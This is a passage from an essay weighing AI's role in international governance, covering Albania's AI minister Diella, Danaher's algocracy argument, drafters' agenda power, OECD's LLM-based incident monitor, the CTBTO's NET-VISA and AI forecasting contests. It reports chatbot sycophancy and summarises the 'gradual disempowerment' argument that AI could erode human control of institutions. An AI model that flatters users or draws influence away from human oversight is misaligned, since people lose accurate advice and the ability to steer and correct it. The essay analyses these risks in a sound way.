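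Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced an AI system named Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Rama said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Firstpost reported a plan to move the awarding of tenders from ministries to Diella step by step. Rama argued that this would reduce subjective decisions and political interference.

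One real argument for delegation is that keeping the final decision with a human might preserve the opportunity for corruption, because a minister who can overrule the system can do so to favor a friend. Delegation also seems safer to try in procurement than in a treaty, because a government can correct one bad contract without renegotiating a whole agreement with a rival.

So far, however, Diella is a minister in title only. Later that month, its digital avatar told parliament "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", DW reported. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament disagreed and asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the presidential decrees behind the appointment.

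The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 but gave Diella no authority. In its announcement, reported in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The judges also found that the case didn't concern an actual constitutional official whose appointment they could review.

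In its full decision, published in November, the court describes Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data, not a minister in the legal sense. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The government's own description has also become more cautious. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the Albanian Media and Information Agency's account of a new procurement system, states that technology will support every step while humans continue to make the decisions. In the accompanying speech, Rama said that work on building the system was ready to begin. Diella would eventually combine information on each company from more than 40 public registers and oversee tasks such as writing technical specifications and evaluating bids. This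 planned role in evaluating bids could give it considerable influence over who wins.

The obvious objection to Diella is that people can still corrupt the system around it, because they choose the criteria, maintain the software and enter the data. Albania's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the agency is now under investigation over an alleged bid-rigging scheme. The allegations show why software that can't take a bribe is not enough to prevent corruption, although they don't show that anyone manipulated Diella.

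Supporters could reply that an AI system would apply the same criteria to every bid and leave records for auditors to examine. That could make corruption easier to detect, provided the auditors were independent and could access the records. But Albania may not need an AI minister to make progress. According to Rama's figures, contracts negotiated without open competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year, before work on the new system had started. This suggests that ordinary reforms can remove some opportunities for corruption, although the figures don't measure corruption directly.

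Diella's mistakes need not be permanent, but only because the system lacks the independence that was supposed to justify it. The presidential decree made Prime Minister Rama directly responsible for Diella. If he can change or withdraw it to correct errors, he can also change it when an honest decision is inconvenient.

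## The case for keeping AI further out of governance

Albania's constitutional court refused to let a machine hold public powers, and many warnings about AI in government are also about machines making decisions. *Humanity's Fate Can't Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025), an opinion essay in Caixin Global, calls on countries to manage AI's risks through a global framework. Caixin's summary of the essay includes António Guterres's position that nobody should leave decisions about nuclear weapons or war to algorithms. Jia and Wang could accept the court's refusal, the call for a global framework and Guterres's position.

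A stricter position is that humans give up too much control even when AI systems only assist. The case for it depends on what makes a public decision legitimate, how much the first draft influences the final decision, and what happens to institutions that no longer need people.

### Legitimacy

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. No machine has to decide anything. An official who picks five incidents from a list that software has ranked is already working in such a system. Danaher's argument is short:

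1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people participate in them and understand them. (Normative.)
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both. (Empirical.)
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher is mainly worried about opacity, which, unlike secrecy, would remain even if the code were published. His example is Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each new item to whichever shelf has space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software.

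Danaher argues that citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors a government's AI system uses, because governments force people to obey the results and treating citizens as equals requires this scrutiny. On his view, taxpayers would need to know which factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not only that it picks them out, but they wouldn't need to understand every technical detail.

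Danaher doubts that human review would be enough to solve the problem. Some systems may be too complex for anyone to review, and only specialists could review the rest, so the public would have to trust the specialists instead. People already defer to experts, but Danaher considers that a compromise worth overcoming if possible, and thinks that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

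The argument applies much more strongly to some kinds of assistance than to others. Anyone can read a draft clause and object to it, even if an AI wrote it. A ranking that places 395 incident reports too low to be noticed is harder to contest, because the affected countries may not know that their reports were on the list. A language model can justify each ranking, but its justification may not describe how it actually produced the ranking.

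Danaher's standard applies to coercive decisions, but much of international AI governance consists of reports and voluntary standards, so the objection is weaker until a government turns one of those voluntary standards into law.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. This could weaken the case against rule by machines, but it does little to help the case for co-governance, where the decision-makers are human officials. They owe the public reasons for their decisions, and they can't give those reasons if they don't understand the advice they followed.

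Danaher sees a trade-off between public understanding and the benefits of algorithms. Algorithms can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and a carefully built system might be less biased than the officials it assists. He therefore doesn't conclude that governments should keep algorithms out. His argument is a reason to demand intelligible systems, and to refuse algorithmic assistance where nobody can supply one.

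### Agenda power

Jia and Wang's division of labour assumes that preparing a decision is separate from making it. The objection is that preparation already settles much of the result:

1. Whoever selects the problems and writes the first draft has a large influence on the outcome. (Empirical.)
2. Under co-governance, AI systems would do much of this work. (Part of the proposal.)
3. Therefore, AI systems would have a large influence on outcomes that humans formally decide.
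4. Humans should control these outcomes in substance as well as in form. (Normative.)
5. Therefore, reserving the final decision for humans is not enough.

A simple vote shows how the first premise could be true. Suppose five states are choosing how strict a rule on reporting AI incidents should be, on a scale from 0 (no rule, as at present) to 10. Their preferred levels are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Each state votes for the option closer to its preferred level, and three votes are enough to win.

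If the only proposal is 7, it passes, because the states at 4, 6 and 9 prefer it to having no rule. If the only proposal is 2, it also passes. The drafter can therefore determine whether the same states adopt a strict rule or a lax one. The drafter loses this power if others can freely propose amendments, because 4 beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. A consensus requirement also limits the drafter, since the state at 1 would reject anything above 2.

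In the UN Security Council, for example, a "penholder" by informal custom drafts the Council's texts on a subject and leads the negotiations. According to *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold or share the pen on most subjects. These three often agreed a draft with China and Russia before the ten elected members saw it. Penholders also influence the timetable, and some of them see long negotiations as a tactical disadvantage because other members have time to raise difficult issues.

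The content of a resolution can depend heavily on who drafts it. In February 2025 the United States alone drafted a UN Security Council resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. The draft did not mention Russia's full-scale invasion or reaffirm Ukraine's territorial integrity. The Council adopted the resolution with ten votes, and its five European members abstained.

The Global Observatory's *Sharing the Pen in the UN Security Council* (2023) reports that some describe the three countries' position as a "de facto monopoly". Defenders reply that resolutions have become long and technical, so the Council needs continuity and efficiency. Supporters of AI drafting could make much the same argument.

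However, penholders are governments with interests and votes, unlike AI systems. International secretariats are a closer comparison because they prepare papers but do not vote. Eckhard and Ege's 2016 review of 83 books and articles found a general consensus that international officials influence policy, though the extent varies with the scope and political importance of the decision.

In *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter in the making of global public policies?*, Ege, Bauer and colleagues (2022) studied 17 decisions at four UN agencies to learn when secretariats influence policy. Drawing on documents and 69 interviews, they found that the secretariat had influenced 11 of the decisions. At the Food and Agriculture Organization, for instance, staff led the work on a 2017 climate strategy throughout, and member states only asked some questions once it was presented to them.

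Ege and colleagues found that even secretariats with little independence could be influential when an issue was both technically complex and politically contested. The International Labour Organization's staff published a report on gaps in the rules for global supply chains, then got a review of the organisation's own standards into the draft resolution. AI governance is also complex and contested, so its secretariats might have similar opportunities, though Ege and colleagues caution against generalising beyond the kind of UN agency they studied.

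One case studied by Ege and colleagues counts against keeping AI further out of governance. UNESCO's secretariat prepared the first draft of a 2019 convention on recognising university qualifications, but it mainly wanted states to reach an agreement and didn't push its own preferences. Ege and colleagues count influence only when a secretariat has a preference, works for it and gets at least part of it. By that test, an AI system with no stake in the outcome might have no influence.

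#### Influence without a preference

That test would miss an important kind of influence, because wording can favour one policy even if its author intended to be neutral. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, accuses the UN's scientific panel of making this mistake in its first report. He compares its definition of AI with earlier ones:

| Definition | How it treats the people behind AI |
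|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and people design their level of autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Drops both "human-defined" and the reference to designing autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Restores autonomy as something people design, but not "human-defined" |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of objectives or designers |

Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere". For example, the panel's report describes chatbots as having developed sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Salvaggio objects that companies strengthened this tendency through training and then released the product. If policymakers read about sycophancy as a chatbot's habit rather than a company's choice, they might look for ways to protect users from it instead of regulating the company.

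Salvaggio's criticism of the definition alone is somewhat harsh. A definition of cars needn't mention car makers, and he acknowledges that the report names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. His sycophancy example is more convincing, because the wording there leaves out the people who could have prevented the problem. He also notes that countries without their own AI researchers may have no other assessment to rely on.

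Salvaggio criticises human experts' language and doesn't address whether AI should assist them. But if 40 experts trying to be neutral can make a political choice through their wording, a language model could too. The phrase "an AI system identified this risk" would raise the same problem, since it leaves out the people who chose the system's data and instructions.

#### Don't secretariats already have this power?

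Supporters of co-governance can reply that unelected staff already select issues and write drafts, so AI would only change who does this work. That is a good reply to anyone who assumes that governments now start without a draft prepared by someone else. Their reliance on staff also means that governments have experience in limiting a drafter's power.

Decision-makers can ignore the work prepared for them. Security Council Report found that penholders sometimes set aside the UN Secretariat's analysis for political reasons, even when it is good. Members can also circulate rival drafts, as Russia often does, or veto a text.

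Governments can also take drafting back from a secretariat. Until around 2010, the UN Secretariat apparently drafted the resolutions renewing the UN's observer force between Israel and Syria. When civil war began in Syria, the United States circulated a draft that discussed the country's political situation, while Russia circulated one that kept to the usual technical language. They merged the two and have drafted the renewals together since then.

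This suggests that delegating a draft is fairly safe while the subject is routine, provided that governments notice when it stops being routine. Problems may be harder to notice when an AI system ranks thousands of reports, because officials who can spot a bad clause in a draft may never see a report that the system ranked too low.

### Gradual loss of influence

Each handover might be reasonable and reversible on its own, yet a long series of them could still leave people with little control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about whole societies. In simplified form it is:

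1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
2. AI can make them less dependent on human work and thought.
3. Competition pushes governments and companies to keep replacing people, even when this reduces human influence.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep elsewhere. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying.
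5. Therefore, many small replacements could leave humans unable to steer their institutions, perhaps permanently.

The premises are all empirical. Kulveit and colleagues support the first by pointing to states that rely on oil revenue. These states need less tax from their citizens, so they can be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly.

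Governments also depend on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to be drawn to AI systems that don't take bribes or challenge authority on principle. Such systems might reduce corruption, but their obedience would remove a check on the government.

The milder scenario closely resembles co-governance. Politicians formally make the decisions, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens still vote, though their votes have less effect on what the government does.

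Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do in response to new technology. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. People organise and fight over technology, and their fears can change its course before the technology does. He therefore expects reversals and sudden shifts rather than the steady decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

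Albania fits Jedlička's account, since 39 members of parliament went to court over an AI minister that had barely started work. But a minister with an avatar is an easy target, and few people would protest against software that sorts submissions for a secretariat. Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice and resist by arguing that the pressures in each area would weaken resistance in the others. Jedlička shows that this outcome is far from inevitable, but it remains possible.

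A bigger problem with using their argument here is that it depends on AI replacing people throughout the economy and the state, and the secretariats of international bodies are a tiny part of either. Barring AI from treaty drafting would do almost nothing to keep governments dependent on taxpayers.

The argument is more useful when applied to skills. The United States and Russia could take over drafting the observer-force resolution because their diplomats knew how to write one. If ministries stopped training drafters because AI systems did the work, governments would keep the right to take back the drafting but might lose the ability to do it.

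Kulveit and colleagues would still give AI a role in governance. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but also better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade them grows with the value of the benefits given up. Such limits would also need international coordination, the slow process that Jia and Wang want AI to speed up.

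### The costs of refusing help

International bodies already struggle with their workload. In August 2025 Guterres complained that Security Council resolutions were three times longer than 30 years earlier and were stretching the Secretariat's capacity. A ban on AI assistance would leave that work to the same staff, and delegations with the most lawyers would keep their advantage.

Small delegations might gain the most from assistance. Security Council Report notes that some smaller African missions lack the resources to hold the pen, so they sometimes prefer to advise the penholder behind the scenes. AI tools could help them write amendments or a full rival draft. In the five-state example, this would move the result away from what the drafter wanted and towards 4. The tools would also weaken the three main penholders' argument that they lead because they have the most capacity and institutional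 memory, but couldn't make those countries share the pen.

Small delegations are also the least able to check the information they receive. Elected members of the Council tend to rely more on the Secretariat's reports during negotiations, so a biased AI summary could mislead them most. Danaher doubts that giving everyone a personal AI assistant would solve this, because most people would depend on others to build it. He also observes that strong chess players could be a liability in human-computer teams because they second-guessed the computer too often. A delegation might likewise get better results by deferring to its assistant, without understanding the negotiation any better.

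The argument about agenda power is the strongest of the three. Evidence from real negotiations supports its main premise, and the argument applies to tools that governments could adopt today. The legitimacy argument is much weaker against a draft that everyone can read, and the gradual disempowerment argument depends on forecasts about entire societies.

Agenda power is still a poor reason to ban AI assistance, because human drafters have it too, and AI could help weaker delegations challenge them. But it does undermine Jia and Wang's boundary between preparation and decision. If choosing which risks governments see is part of deciding, humans should control that choice too. Governments could set the ranking criteria themselves and give every delegation access to the 395 reports that didn't reach the top five. They could also require an AI drafting system to produce several versions of a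 text and mark the policy differences, so that delegates don't have to start from a single draft.

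## Can AI identify risks and give early warning?

AI systems already do part of what Jia and Wang propose. Since 2023 the OECD has run a public monitor that searches the world's news for harm involving AI, and since November 2024 language models have done most of the sorting. The monitor's results therefore help test an unstated premise of co-governance, that AI can do preparatory work well enough to be useful.

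The monitor mostly detects harm that has already happened or nearly happened. An early warning has to arrive while someone can still prevent the harm, so it often requires a forecast.

### How the OECD monitor works

The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. In an incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. When a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose, the event is a hazard if a nurse notices in time and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill.

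OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs every day. As of 2025, it had six steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 of these a day.
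2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem to involve no incident or hazard.
3. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
4. The same two models classify the individual articles about the event, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles about a supposed incident describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, the event counts as unrelated.
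5. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, reads three articles from highly ranked outlets. It writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type and severity of harm, and who was affected.
6. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

People wrote the definitions and designed the process, but the OECD describes no step where a person checks individual labels before publication. It also says it does not independently verify the news reports and that entries may contain errors and omissions. These disclaimers are reasonable for an index of news stories, but a government therefore has to check an entry itself before acting on it.

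The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's daily output, about 10 incidents or hazards from 1,000 events and an average of 30, and does not explain the difference. Either way, the models discard at least 97% of the events they receive, so mistakes in discarding events matter at least as much as mistakes in the published entries.

The monitor processes events one to four days after they happen, which gives newspapers time to cover them. That is fast for international governance, where the UN's scientific panel publishes one main report a year. The monitor's three models all come from one company and are now several generations old. Newer models would probably misread fewer articles.

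### How often the labels are wrong

The OECD's methodology includes no error rates, but researchers have tested a similar tool. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents that relies on volunteers' reports. Simon Mylius built a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to sort these incidents by type of risk and rate their severity in ten categories of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss.

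In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the AI model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. In a few cases the gap was much wider, sometimes because the original reports were inconsistent or contained little information. Commentary in the news reports had also misled the model, so Mylius made it rate severity from a plain list of the reported harms. The tool records a short justification for every rating, which helps people find out what went wrong. Mylius advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

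An error rate of 20% is less alarming if experts also disagree with each other. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which now runs the tool as its AI Incident Tracker, examined this in a small pilot study, described in the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts classified ten incidents separately, then resolved their differences to reach a consensus. Researchers compared eight language models' classifications with that consensus.

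The experts often disagreed about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the consensus at least this well, and MIT concluded that language models can approach the reliability of expert review.

However, this comparison somewhat favors the models. The agreement score between two experts reflects the mistakes of both, while the models were scored against a consensus that the experts reached after correcting some of their mistakes. A model as good as one expert would therefore tend to score above 0.31.

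The models did much worse when they had to assign incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight agreed with the experts less than they would have by chance. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to help regulators, since the risk level affects which legal duties apply. The models made errors in both directions, underestimating the risk in 57% of them.

MIT then asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as closely as the experts agreed with each other on all five classification schemes. But the researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, so the result may not hold for new incidents. MIT plans a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing.

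### What the news leaves out

Even a perfect classifier can only classify the reports it receives. When the OECD launched the monitor, it called incidents reported in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". It has since been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

News coverage is also a biased sample. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for harm to American workers. The monitor listed 600 such incidents between January 2023 and August 2024, drawn from 6,744 news reports. They were concentrated in arts and entertainment, probably in part because the Hollywood strikes over AI attracted heavy coverage. A policymaker who counted entries might conclude that actors and screenwriters are at greater risk from AI than warehouse staff.

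The categories caused further problems. The monitor's "workers" label covered both people whose jobs AI had changed and the engineers who build AI. The AI Incident Database had no direct filter for workers, so Ledford searched it by keyword and sorted the results by hand, which produced 57 labour incidents out of 721. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. Ledford concluded that the two trackers were not detailed and reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers.

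Ledford collected this data three months before the OECD switched to language models, which may have improved the labels. But the monitor still depends on news, so even with language models it can't detect a warehouse accident that no newspaper covers.

Newspapers also influence how the monitor describes the events they do cover. After Amazon developed a hiring tool that discriminated against women, some reports blamed sexist data while others portrayed the algorithm as better than human judgement. Taking the most common label among the articles helps when journalists have investigated separately, but much less when ten outlets reprint the same agency story, because the monitor then counts one journalist's account ten times.

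This makes trends hard to interpret. An OECD working paper from February 2026, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes and found that some were gaining share of coverage and others losing it. A theme's share of coverage could fall because the danger has diminished or because editors have lost interest. The total number of reported incidents is rising, but their share of all AI-related news events has stayed about the same, so some of the increase may reflect more news about AI rather than more harm per use.

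The bigger problem for early warning is that news coverage often comes late, because developers usually notice risks first. A government that wants to know sooner would gain more from requiring companies to report their test results than from using a better AI model to analyze news.

### Why rare events cause false alarms

In the video-labelling example, more than a third of the detection tool's flags were false. The share could be higher for AI incidents, because they make up a small fraction of AI news. Suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards, and that a filter catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 98% of the other events (its specificity). These rates are assumptions, not measurements of the OECD monitor.

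The filter flags 9 of the 10 real events, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20. So fewer than a third of its 29 flags are correct, even though it classifies nearly 98% of all events correctly.

A second filter with the same accuracy could solve most of this problem, but only if it makes different mistakes:

| Filters used | Real events flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
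|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| Two filters with independent errors | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Two filters that share half their false alarms | 8.1 | 10.1 | 45% |
| Two filters with identical errors | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |

The OECD's two classification models probably share some errors, since one company built both and they apply the same definitions. A confusing summary that misleads the smaller model could easily mislead the larger one too. Classifying the articles separately adds some independence, because the models then read full texts instead of a summary. A human reader or a model from another developer would probably add more.

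If the small model discards a real incident, it never reaches the larger one. The OECD could instead keep every event that either model flags. If the models' errors are independent, this would catch 9.9 of the 10 real events a day but produce 39 false alarms, so someone would have to check about 49 events a day. Compared with keeping only the events that both models flag, that is about 1.8 more real events a day and about 39 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the incidents are and how much staff time costs. Governments should make that choice, just as they should choose the criteria for ranking reports.

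Human checks would be feasible at this scale. At 15 minutes each, a person could check 30 entries in seven and a half hours, about one working day. A reviewer could not read all of the 970 or so discarded events as carefully, but could check a random 50 each day. In the one-filter example, the discarded pile contains one real event a day, and the reviewer would find one about every 19 days. After a year, these finds would give the OECD a rough estimate of how much its monitor misses.

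### How the nuclear test ban body uses machine learning

An older treaty regime already combines automatic detection with human review. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but is not yet in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. In the meantime, a preparatory commission, usually known as the CTBTO, runs the treaty's monitoring system. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations were certified by the end of 2025. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

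The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where software picks out possible signals. Another program works out which signals came from the same event, such as an earthquake in Chile that dozens of stations recorded at different times. Human analysts then review the list of events, delete false ones, correct locations and add events that the software missed. The centre sends the results to member states "for their assessment", so governments decide whether an event looks like a nuclear test.

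A machine-learning program called NET-VISA now does the matching. Unlike a language model, it uses an explicit statistical model of how signals travel and how likely each station is to detect them. It searches for the set of events that best explains the signals, taking into account which stations detected nothing. It learns from events analysts have confirmed and updates most of its estimates every week.

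NET-VISA's main benefit is that it misses fewer events. Between July 2018 and July 2019, it missed 14% of the events in the analysts' reviewed bulletin, while the older program missed 30%. False alarms hardly changed. About 53% of NET-VISA's events had no match in the bulletin, compared with 56% for the older program, although some of these were real events that too few stations had recorded to qualify for the bulletin.

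More than half of the program's output doesn't make the bulletin. That would be a serious problem if governments received the output directly, but it is manageable in Vienna because analysts check it first. In an early test, the software and the analysts together produced a better list than either would have alone. The analysts reviewed three days of data a second time, with 116 extra suggestions from NET-VISA. They confirmed 42 as real events that they had missed, and rejected the rest.

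All analysts began using NET-VISA as a supplement in January 2018. Over roughly the next three years, their full list of events grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day. Natural variation in earthquakes may explain part of that increase.

NET-VISA treats events as more likely where earthquakes are common, but its designers gave every location some probability of an event. This matters because a program trained mostly on earthquakes might otherwise miss a nuclear test in a place where earthquakes are rare. When the designers ran it on data from North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, the unusual location lowered the event's score by about 13 points, out of more than 800, and the signals were strong enough to outweigh that reduction. A system for detecting AI risks would need a similar safeguard, since the most worrying incidents may be unlike anything in its training data.

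The CTBTO was very cautious about adopting the program. Research began in 2009, and in 2025 a working group of member states approved NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts' review. AI governance can't wait 16 years for each tool, but it could copy the CTBTO's method of running the new system alongside the old one, having people check both, and switching once the results justified it.

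The comparison with AI incidents has limits. Seismologists can test their software against earthquakes and explosions whose locations they know to within five kilometres. Incident trackers have no comparable set of known cases, since two experts often disagree about how severe an incident was. The CTBTO also has its own instruments in 89 countries, under a treaty that lists each station, while the OECD has to rely on what journalists choose to report. The OECD's monitor could copy the CTBTO's human review fairly cheaply, but it could not copy the network of instruments.

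### From detection to forecasting

Detection can warn governments about kinds of harm that have already occurred. If chatbots have given dangerous medical advice in three countries, a fourth country can act before it happens there. A new kind of harm has no past incidents to detect, so governments need forecasts. The original OECD monitor had a filter for "future threats", but it only selected news about possible future threats and didn't estimate how likely they were.

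Researchers test forecasting by asking for the probability of a future event and waiting to see what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

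The Forecasting Research Institute uses such scores in ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where many people bet on or estimate the chance of an event.

In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system ranked highest among them, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast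 on the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

This was slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had measured a gap of 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress, and estimated that AI would close it in November 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its statistical comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

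However, a contest with up-to-date human forecasts gives a similar result. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by about 12 points.

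Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now considers them close to human performance (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

The best AI systems forecast about as well as leading human experts on contest questions. Warning governments about AI risks differs from answering such questions in at least three ways.

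#### No market to copy

For each market question, ForecastBench shows its contestants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can do fairly well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 contestants with the market price. It found that 442 did significantly worse and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

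ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The leading systems can search for information, so they might do much better without a price than these basic models did. The superforecasters also saw prices and could have copied them too. But a new AI risk would often have no market, and neither the leading systems nor the superforecasters had to forecast without a price.

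#### Rare disasters barely affect the score

Suppose a forecasting contest covers 1,000 possible disasters, 10 of which happen. A forecaster who gives every disaster a 0% chance gets a Brier score of 0.010, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives a 50% chance to the 10 that happen and to 10 that don't, and 0% to the rest. The second would be extremely valuable to a government, but their score is only 0.005 lower.

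The scores of a system that never warns anyone and one that warns about every disaster therefore differ by only 0.005. This is less than a third of the 0.017 gap that the Forecasting Research Institute equated with a year of AI progress. A good average score on ordinary questions is very weak evidence that a system would notice a rare catastrophe.

The ForecastBench questions resolved by April 2026 also leaned towards the shortest time horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published that month. But diplomats may need a year or more of warning, since even a voluntary standard takes time to negotiate.

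#### Someone has to ask the question

Organizers of a forecasting contest supply the questions, but in governance much of the difficulty is thinking of them. For example, before anyone can forecast whether an AI agent will shut down a hospital's computers for more than a day before July 2027, someone has to imagine that risk and define it precisely enough to check.

Good Judgment already uses AI to generate questions for its human forecasters. A secretariat could ask several models to suggest risks based on incident reports and test results. Experts from different countries could then choose which risks to forecast and add any that the models had missed.

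Governments would also have to decide in advance what probability justifies action. If a precaution costs €1 million and would prevent €50 million of harm, it is worth taking at any probability above 2%. The system would then need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and it is hard to verify that it can. If it gives 500 different events a 2% chance each, about 10 should happen, but anything from 4 to 16 could happen by chance even if the forecasts were accurate. An AI system could make those 500 forecasts in a day, but governments would have to wait for the outcomes before they knew how far to trust the forecasts.

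## Can AI draft rules, and would that speed agreement?

Even when governments know from a forecast that harm is likely, someone still has to write a rule to prevent it. Jia and Wang would let AI help with this "preliminary design", which includes summarising what people have said about a problem, drafting a text, and judging which proposals are both sound and acceptable. Governments and researchers have tried using AI for all of these tasks, mostly within single countries.

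Doing this work well is different from speeding up agreement. A good draft saves little time if governments spend most of the process arguing.

### Summarising what people submit

The British government has a tool called Consult for analysing responses to public consultations. A language model proposes a list of themes for each question. The officials running the consultation settle the list by adding, editing or removing themes, and the model then assigns every response to one or more of them.

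Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and found it generally good at matching responses to themes. Its F1 score was 0.76 out of 1, according to the government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Both wrong and missing labels lower this score. For example, if a batch of responses should have 100 labels and the tool assigns 100, of which 76 are right, it has added 24 wrong labels and missed 24 correct ones, so it scores 0.76.

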